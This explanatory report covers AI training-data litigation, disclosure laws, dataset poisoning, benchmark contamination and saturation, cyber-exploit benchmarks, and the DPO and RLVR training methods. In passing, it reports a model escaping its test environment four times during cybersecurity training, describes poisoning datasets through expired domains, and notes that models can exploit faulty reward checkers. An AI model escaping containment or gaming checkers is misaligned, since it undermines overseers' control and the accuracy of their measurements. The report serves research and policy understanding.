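Authors who sue a company can demand documents that it would not otherwise publish. Three cases in one federal court in California concern Books3 or The Pile. They have reached different stages, so their evidence differs in strength.

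The evidence that AI companies use public datasets is strongest for Meta. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl. The rest came from sources including Wikipedia, the code site GitHub, the research archive arXiv, and two book collections, Project Gutenberg and Books3. Judge Vince Chhabria set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

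Books3 was a documented source for early Llama models, but it was only a small part of the books that Meta eventually gathered. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers books free regardless of copyright, to test whether such books improved its models. It also tried to buy licences from publishers but received only one price proposal. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. In early 2024 it downloaded an even larger collection, Anna's Archive.

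Chhabria ruled that training on the thirteen plaintiffs' books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. He stressed that the plaintiffs had presented no evidence that Llama's output would damage the market for their books. He wrote that copying without permission would probably be illegal in most such cases.

Anthropic's use of Books3 is also documented, though with less detail about its models. According to the same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), co-founder Ben Mann downloaded the collection of 196,640 books in January or February 2021, knowing that the copies were pirated. Anthropic later took at least five million books from LibGen and two million from another pirate library. Its engineers trained different models on different selections from all three.

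It is well established that Anthropic downloaded Books3, but Judge William Alsup didn't say which versions of Claude were trained on it or how much of their data it supplied. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes but then withdrew it, and a dispute over the document was still pending. At that stage of the case, Alsup also had to draw inferences in the authors' favour, and he held the gaps in the record against Anthropic. His order describes Books3 as a separate download, so it is not evidence that Anthropic used the rest of The Pile.

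Alsup found that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion.

On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar ruled that three authors had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained a model called Megatron 345M on a dataset containing their books, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not decide whether it is true. The authors' lawyers say that Nvidia's documentation for its Megatron models named The Pile as the source of the training data, according to Piracy Monitor's *Judge admonishes nVidia of dragging its feet in infringement lawsuit*. If so, the claim is based on information that Nvidia disclosed voluntarily, which helps to explain why companies have become more secretive.

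None of the three cases is against OpenAI or Google, and the orders in the Meta and Anthropic cases contain little information about models from 2025 onward.

### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. One of them, California's AB 2013, took effect at the start of 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the first responses. OpenAI mentioned synthetic data and steps to reduce personal information. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to Gemini, and acknowledged that it might train on copyrighted material and consumer information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. The paper concludes that none of the three responses is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. Statements this general can confirm that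 a company uses public web data, but an author can't learn from them whether a particular collection such as Books3 was included. xAI has objected to the law, arguing that disclosure would give others a "roadmap" to how it builds its models.

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training content on an official form, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face for SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative for Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash for Bielik, and Bria AI for an image model. Their assessment also included a similar document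 that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model.

The researchers scored each document against a list of 242 items. Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 93%, and Phi-4 lowest, at 33%. On public datasets, SmolLM3 scored 96% and Phi-4 less than 4%. In the part of the form about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria's form needed little detail because the company says it trained only on licensed data.

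The best summary so far covers a model whose developers had already published their data. Even a carefully completed form can leave out most of a model's training data. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so its summary describes the Polish additions, but Mistral had published nothing about the original data. The EU could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The January search therefore shows what companies did when they faced no penalty, and the larger developers may have complied since.

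### Hazards of publishing a dataset

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He had used LAION's safety scores to narrow down the links, then checked the pictures with PhotoDNA, a system that recognizes known abuse images by digital fingerprint. He also searched for pictures similar to the matches. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, having removed 2,236 links using lists of known images and web addresses from child-protection groups.

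The number is tiny compared with five billion, but anyone who had downloaded the pictures could have possessed illegal material without knowing it. Fingerprint matching also misses images that no agency has catalogued, so the cleaned set may still contain illegal images. LAION couldn't retrieve other people's copies or retrain the models trained on them. It could only offer the new version as a guide for cleaning old ones.

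Text datasets can also expose personal details. When Ai2 collected academic PDFs for Dolma 3, it had language models sort the documents by type, because a name and employer are normal in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. The process removed 4.9% of the PDFs it examined. Anyone who downloads the dataset can see any personal details the process missed, whereas a company that keeps its data private exposes such details only if its model repeats them.

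Copyright law may also treat a publisher of data more harshly than a company that trains in secret. Chhabria distinguished copying a book from distributing it, and his fair-use ruling covered only copying. Alsup noted that no infringing copies had reached Claude's users. A group that publishes a dataset, however, distributes the text itself. Books3 was especially easy to reuse because it came as plain text paired with file names, so anyone could rebuild the separate books, according to the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Software that helps others fetch a dataset can also bring legal trouble. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the authors suing Nvidia complain that it gave customers scripts to download and prepare The Pile. Tigar allowed their claim that Nvidia contributed to other people's infringement to go forward.

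Datasets, like model weights, stay in circulation after their publishers withdraw them. The original hosts of Books3 and The Pile took them down in 2023, but *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports phrase counts from a searchable index of 383 billion tokens of The Pile. The authors suing Nvidia say that parts of Books3 also survive in a later dataset, SlimPajama. According to Alsup, Anthropic planned to "store everything forever" from the books it had collected.

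Poisoning is deliberate contamination, in which an attacker plants material to change how a model behaves. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that datasets made of links are easy to attack, because a web address can change hands after the publisher has checked it. They estimated that for $60 someone could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M. If the publisher provides a fingerprint of every image, users can reject replacements, but this check also rejects images that someone has merely resized. A dataset that includes the text itself, as Dolma does, avoids this attack, though an attacker can still plant pages before the crawl. Companies that crawl the web privately face that risk too, and outsiders can't help them look for planted pages.

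### What open data lets outsiders check

Thiel could find the abuse images because LAION had published its links and safety scores. Nobody outside a company can run the same search on a private dataset, so the lack of similar reports about closed models is only weak evidence that their data is cleaner.

Researchers can also search open datasets for the origin of a model's phrases. *Who Put the I in AI?* does this for the way a model talks about itself, counting expressions in The Pile, an older version of Dolma and the post-training data for OLMo 2. Even with open data, the method has limits. The older Dolma isn't exactly the data OLMo 2 was trained on. Part of the post-training data consists of pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the count doesn't separate them, so a phrase may be common there because it appears in many rejected answers, which training discourages.

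To check for leaked test questions, Li and colleagues searched their dataset for pages that contained an MMLU question and one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained the model again. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably do not explain its good result. The search would have missed reworded questions.

Open datasets may eventually help to settle what closed models were trained on. In a membership test, a researcher tries to infer from a model's responses to a text whether that text was in its training data. Researchers have to validate these tests on models whose training data is public, so that they can check the answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides a benchmark for this using OLMo 2, whose smaller models were trained on one pass through 4 trillion tokens and whose largest was trained on 6 trillion, the equivalent of one and a half passes.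 The benchmark controls for misleading differences between texts inside and outside the training data. If all the outside texts were newer, for example, a test could score well just by recognizing recent topics, and an author could not rely on it in court to show that a model was trained on a particular book.

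## Academic benchmarks as targets for AI companies

AI companies say little about their training data, but they publish test scores with almost every new model, and many of the tests come from universities. When a benchmark becomes popular, it changes what developers work on. One company reports its score at a launch, rivals report theirs so that customers can compare, and engineers start choosing data and training methods that raise the score. The best models soon score close to the maximum. By then the questions and answers have also spread across the web, where crawlers collect them for training, and developers move to a harder test. SWE-bench, a programming test from Princeton, was retired less than two and a half years after publication.

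### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

Most early coding benchmarks were self-contained puzzles that could be solved in a few lines. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead built its tasks from repairs that programmers had already made to real software. On GitHub, users report faults in "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each repair and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

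The model receives the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, plus others (a median of 51) that check whether existing functions still work. The model solves the task only if every test passes. Since no person has to read the code, a company can run the benchmark as often as it likes. Developers can also take other repairs from GitHub and use the same kind of automatic check as the reward in reinforcement learning. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 issues and their repairs, from 37 other projects, as training material.

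The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Finding the fault was much of the difficulty. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average repair changed 33 of them. The models couldn't read that much text, so a search program picked files for them, and at one setting it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. When Claude 2 was given the right files, it solved 4.8%.

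Later systems let the model search the files and run code itself. The software around the model, called a scaffold, can affect the score as much as the model does. GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI took up SWE-bench partly for safety reasons. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, it used the test to help judge how well a model could act on its own. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it was. OpenAI therefore had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. In one discarded task, a user complained that a program ignored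 a setting. To pass the hidden test, the model had to produce a warning in the exact words that the program's developers had agreed on in a discussion it couldn't see.

In August 2024 OpenAI and the original team published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the full set. The new set had a smaller share of long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. Companies soon made SWE-bench Verified their standard coding benchmark.

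| Date | Test | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | 20% (best agents) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (best model) |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (best model) |

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks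 are still 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, and all three reproduced some repairs or task descriptions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

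These examples prove exposure, but they don't show how many points each model gained from it. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues compared models' results on tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. Either contamination grew later, or the early models were too weak to use what they had memorised. The team also pointed out that others could keep adding new tasks, but companies kept comparing their models on the same 500 tasks.

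OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test from Scale AI, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% were broken, while human engineers found 34.1%. Some faults caused good repairs to be rejected, which lowered scores, and others let incomplete repairs pass, which raised them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

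OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published score should come with a record of such checks. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes about memorisation to their scores in 2026 but kept reporting the scores. Companies have also turned to private tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", which nobody outside the company can run.

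By late 2026 a company could launch a coding model without reporting a SWE-bench score. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists five other tests in the table of coding results in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). One of them, Terminal-Bench, also came out of academia, at Stanford. SWE-bench is still useful for comparing small or older models, but a difference of a few points between two of the strongest models no longer means much.

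### LMArena and its critics

LMArena has no answer key to leak. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the estimated chance that a voter prefers A is

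1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes.

In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that LMArena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The best of many scores tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a random error whose standard deviation was 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

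Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies received far more data from the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. In their experiment, adding conversations from the site to a model's fine-tuning data roughly doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions.

LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, that it had published this policy, and that new votes after a release correct a lucky early result. It also disputed some of the figures and pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so gains there may not carry over to human votes. New votes do correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits voters' taste. In April 2025, an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation,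 reached second place. The downloadable version later placed around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not met its expectations of developers, and tightened its rules. The Llama 4 case doesn't depend on the analysis by Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticised.

### CyberGym and ExploitBench

Security tests have gone through the same cycle faster. *CyberGym* (2025), also from Berkeley, uses 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the program's code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. The best systems initially succeeded on about 20% of the tasks. They also found 34 previously unreported flaws, which suggests that the tasks resemble real security work.

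A crash is only the start of an attack. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to take control of a computer, and building one is much harder than crashing the software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit. Both researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also at the security company Bugcrowd. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 confines that code to an area of memory called the sandbox, so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the program. ExploitBench leaves the sandbox and the other usual defences switched on.

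| Stage | Milestones | What the model has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Its input runs the faulty lines of code |
| Trigger it | 3 | The faulty version crashes or misbehaves and the repaired one doesn't |
| Gain control inside the sandbox | 4 | It can forge objects, and read and change the sandbox's memory |
| Get past the sandbox | 5 | It can find, read and change memory elsewhere in the program |
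| Take over | 2 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own |

The model receives the flawed code and the official repair, which shows where the flaw was, and has 300 turns, with one action per turn. A program does all the grading. To check whether the model can read memory outside the sandbox, for instance, the program puts a random number there, gives the model's exploit the address and checks whether the exploit returns the same number. It repeats such checks with memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails.

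In the first results, from May 2026, eight publicly available models could routinely trigger crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and it did so for a single flaw. Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code using 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that counted only crashes would not have shown most of this difference.

The headline score includes credit for milestones short of full code execution, so it isn't the share of flaws that a model can exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving full code execution on any of the flaws.

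Two newer tests are broader. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym to finding and repairing flaws, with 920 examples. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks, in which a model has to break in and retrieve a secret code. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8, and the rest involve the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that in two-hour runs with the defences off, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 codes, 69 of them without using the intended flaw. The main score excludes those 69, although the route makes no difference to an attacker.

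### Who reports the results

Companies use these tests to advertise their models as well as to assess risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called its CyberGym performance "state of the art" in a post that TestingCatalog reproduced. Morano (2026) gives the score as 85.6%, up from 20% in the first results about a year earlier. In September, less than four months after ExploitBench was released, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). That score is for the model with its safeguards relaxed. The version OpenAI released refuses to write exploits.

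Governments also rely on academic benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly examined Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published their findings four days before its weights were due. The way K3 was hosted limited what they could run (CAISI, 2026). Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, so 41 tasks from a university were briefly the main quantitative basis for an official judgment on a major release. Relying on one benchmark also made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

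The institutes also build their own tests. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, and made harder ones after Mythos Preview completed an earlier network in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run. Government tests can evidently saturate within months too.

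### Academic safety tests in system cards

A system card is a company's description of a model's tests and risks. Anthropic used several academic tests in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. It reported scores of about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks from Stanford, and 66% on CyberGym. It also used BBQ, a test of social bias from New York University. Some BBQ questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that nobody can know, but a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype.

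OpenAI's safety material for GPT-6 Astra includes ExploitBench. But companies choose which tests to report, and a test that only one company reports can't be used to compare its models with those of its rivals.

Many other academic safety tests are hard to use. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen et al., 2026) examined all 31 that met its criteria and appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. The tests covered jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text a model reads) and false statements. Two researchers tried to run each published program, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs. Only 39% (12 of the 31) ran without changes, and four had no public code. Only 16% had flawless installation instructions, and 6% discussed ethical risks. Some published successful jailbreaks with no warning or access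 control.

Broken code also makes results less reliable. When OpenAI changed its programming library, benchmarks that didn't specify which version to use stopped working. Each user then had to repair the code, so the results two papers report for the same benchmark may come from different tests.

Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks received more citations if they were by prominent researchers or if their code ran straight away. Other measures of code quality made no significant difference. Citations reflect only what researchers mention, so the study doesn't establish whether companies choose benchmarks in the same way. A company with its own engineers may care less about whether a benchmark is difficult to install, and more about whether customers recognise its name.

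### Should researchers publish tests of dangerous abilities?

A good test of a dangerous ability can also help to train models in that ability. ExploitBench is close to a ready-made training environment. It grades every attempt automatically and gives credit for partial progress, which helps a model learn a skill when it rarely succeeds outright. Lee and Brumley have published all the code. When Cognition added cybersecurity tasks to the training of SWE-2.1, the model scored 80.0% on ExploitBench, up from 36.1% for the previous version. During that training, the model also found new ways out of its test environment four times.

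This shows that a developer can deliberately improve this ability, but it doesn't prove that Cognition trained on ExploitBench. Its model's score on ExploitGym also more than doubled, from 12.1% to 27.3%, so the model probably learned something more general than 41 answers. A published test may not add much, because the raw material is already public. Google publishes its fixes to V8 and offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw like these. OpenAI built its own additional set from 20 recent V8 flaws. Withholding ExploitBench would probably have hindered a small developer more than a large one.

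The argument for publishing such tests is that outsiders would otherwise have to take a company's word for what its model can do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough for it, so the company reported how well the model found and exploited unknown flaws. Outsiders can hardly check such claims while the flaws remain secret. ExploitBench let them compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models on the same tasks and with the same number of turns. Anthropic ran its own models but gave the full transcripts to the ExploitBench team, which verified the results. This is weaker than an independent test but much better than an unsupported number, and the benefit seems to outweigh the modest help that publication gives developers.

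Public benchmarks become less useful as their answers spread. OpenAI built a newer set of security flaws because it feared contamination. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. The drop from 100% on ExploitBench doesn't measure cheating, because the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI emphasises full code execution on them, while ExploitBench also rewards earlier stages. Because the new set is private, nobody outside OpenAI can check what caused the drop.

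An independent body can instead publish its method and keep the questions private. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, did this with its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models can help with practical laboratory problems. Anthropic has used the test in its system cards. Such a body has to keep writing new questions and still needs access to each unreleased model, which a company may refuse.

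## Academic models and training methods

Large developers rarely need the weights of academic models, because they can afford to train something stronger. The main exception is in image generation, where a start-up paid for a university group's next model and built its products on it. Large developers can, however, apply a good academic training method to their own models. In language models, the academic method that companies have adopted most openly is direct preference optimisation, a training formula from Stanford.

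### Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the model estimates that noise. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the squared difference between the added noise and the estimate. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 25 to 1,000 steps.

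Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that training the strongest ones would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on an A100. Much of that computation went into fine detail that people can hardly see.

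The team, mostly at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the grid. They then trained the diffusion model on these grids, which they called latents. The slow, repeated steps now happen on the small grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each (16,384 numbers). The grid is a forty-eighth of the picture's size.

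A separate network turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers, which the diffusion model uses through attention. The queries come from the picture, and the keys and values come from the prompt. The first Stable Diffusion used the text network from CLIP, a model whose weights OpenAI had published.

Rombach and colleagues could compare different grid sizes using one A100 chip per experiment. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, took 150,000 A100-hours to train, according to its model card, or about 17 years on a single chip. Stability AI, a London start-up, donated the computing, and its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, put the market price at about $600,000. Most university groups could not spend that much on one model, but it was a low price for a company that wanted a product.

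Stability AI sold image generation and released a series of successors. The full title of *SDXL* (2023) describes the model as an improvement on latent diffusion. Rombach and Blattmann joined the company, then left and co-founded Black Forest Labs, whose Flux image generators also work on latents. By then, Stability AI had replaced the central network of the 2021 design with a transformer in Stable Diffusion 3. So even where a company built on an academic model, the original weights were out of date within a few years, though the method lasted longer.

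### Direct preference optimisation

By 2023 the usual way to train a language model to give answers that people like was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores, the model assumes that a person prefers answer 1 with probability

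σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

LMArena's rating formula has the same form on a different scale. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which is included because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. This procedure involves several models at once and is often unstable.

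Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from a known result. For any reward r, the model that maximises the expression above is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

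The formula is no use for computing π* directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

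L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and lowered that of the rejected answer to −1. The preferred answer is then 7.4 (e²) times as likely as it was under the starting model, and the rejected answer is 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55.

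| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | β | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The first row is the start of training, when the two models are identical. The last row shows why a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The same amount of drift has already removed most of the loss, so drifting further would reduce it only slightly. The third row shows a weakness of the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two answers and so can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster.

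Each pair's influence on the model also shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. At a margin of 0.3 the weight is σ(−0.3), or about 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments, the method matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at summaries and single-turn dialogue, and was better at controlling the sentiment of text. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, so others had to test whether the method worked on larger ones.

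### Company use of DPO, and what came after

Several companies soon reported using the method, usually called DPO. Mistral's paper on Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek's first language-model paper, both from January 2024, describe fine-tuning on example answers and then applying DPO. Microsoft used it for Phi-3 and Alibaba for Qwen2. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, gives the most detailed account. Meta preferred DPO to the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm because it took less computing and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta set β to 0.1 and added a second term to the loss to keep the preferred answers from becoming less likely, the problem in the table's third row.

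These reports are strong evidence because the companies name the method and sometimes give their settings, but they mostly concern open-weight models. OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service for customers in December 2024, but this doesn't show that it trained ChatGPT with DPO. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model suite, cites DPO as proof that universities still drive advances in methods, which is fair for the open-weight models of 2024.

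DPO has since lost its central place. Basic DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model gets no feedback on new answers it generates. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, reinforcement learning can keep training the model on its new attempts. DeepSeek moved to such methods during 2024. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described DPO as a light final step after reinforcement learning.

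Academic developers still use this method, but at different stages of training. Ai2 applied it to Olmo 3 before reinforcement learning, while the Swiss Apertus 1.5 models go through it afterwards. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the smaller Apertus model learned from pairs generated during training, which partly makes up for the limits of a fixed set of pairs.

### Tülu, OLMo and checkable answers

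Ai2 released the first of its OLMo models (now written Olmo) in early 2024. It also develops the Tülu post-training recipes, which it first applied to other developers' models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both before leaving Ai2 in 2026, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Tülu 2 was the first public model on which DPO worked well at 70 billion parameters. That result helped answer the question the Stanford experiments had left open.

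In late 2024, the team built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3 base models and tried to beat Meta's own post-training. The Tülu 3 paper introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. In this method, a program checks each answer, replacing a reward model that imitates human preferences. A mathematics answer earns the reward only if it matches the known solution. A program can just as easily check whether a response has exactly three paragraphs, if the prompt asked for that. The model can't earn the reward by sounding convincing, although it can still exploit a faulty checker.

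Ai2 named this approach and published a complete recipe for it, with data and code. Researchers had already used the idea to train coding models, rewarding them for passing tests. Two months before Tülu 3, OpenAI had announced o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, but it did not publish the method.

In February 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model attempt each question several times and compares every attempt with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a value of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Using the group's average removes the need for a second network to predict how well the model will do. In January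 2025 DeepSeek used GRPO on a large base model with simple rule-based rewards, and the model began to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. That result, more than Tülu 3, persuaded other developers to train reasoning models this way. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Ai2 was too slow to react, even though it had been doing similar work.

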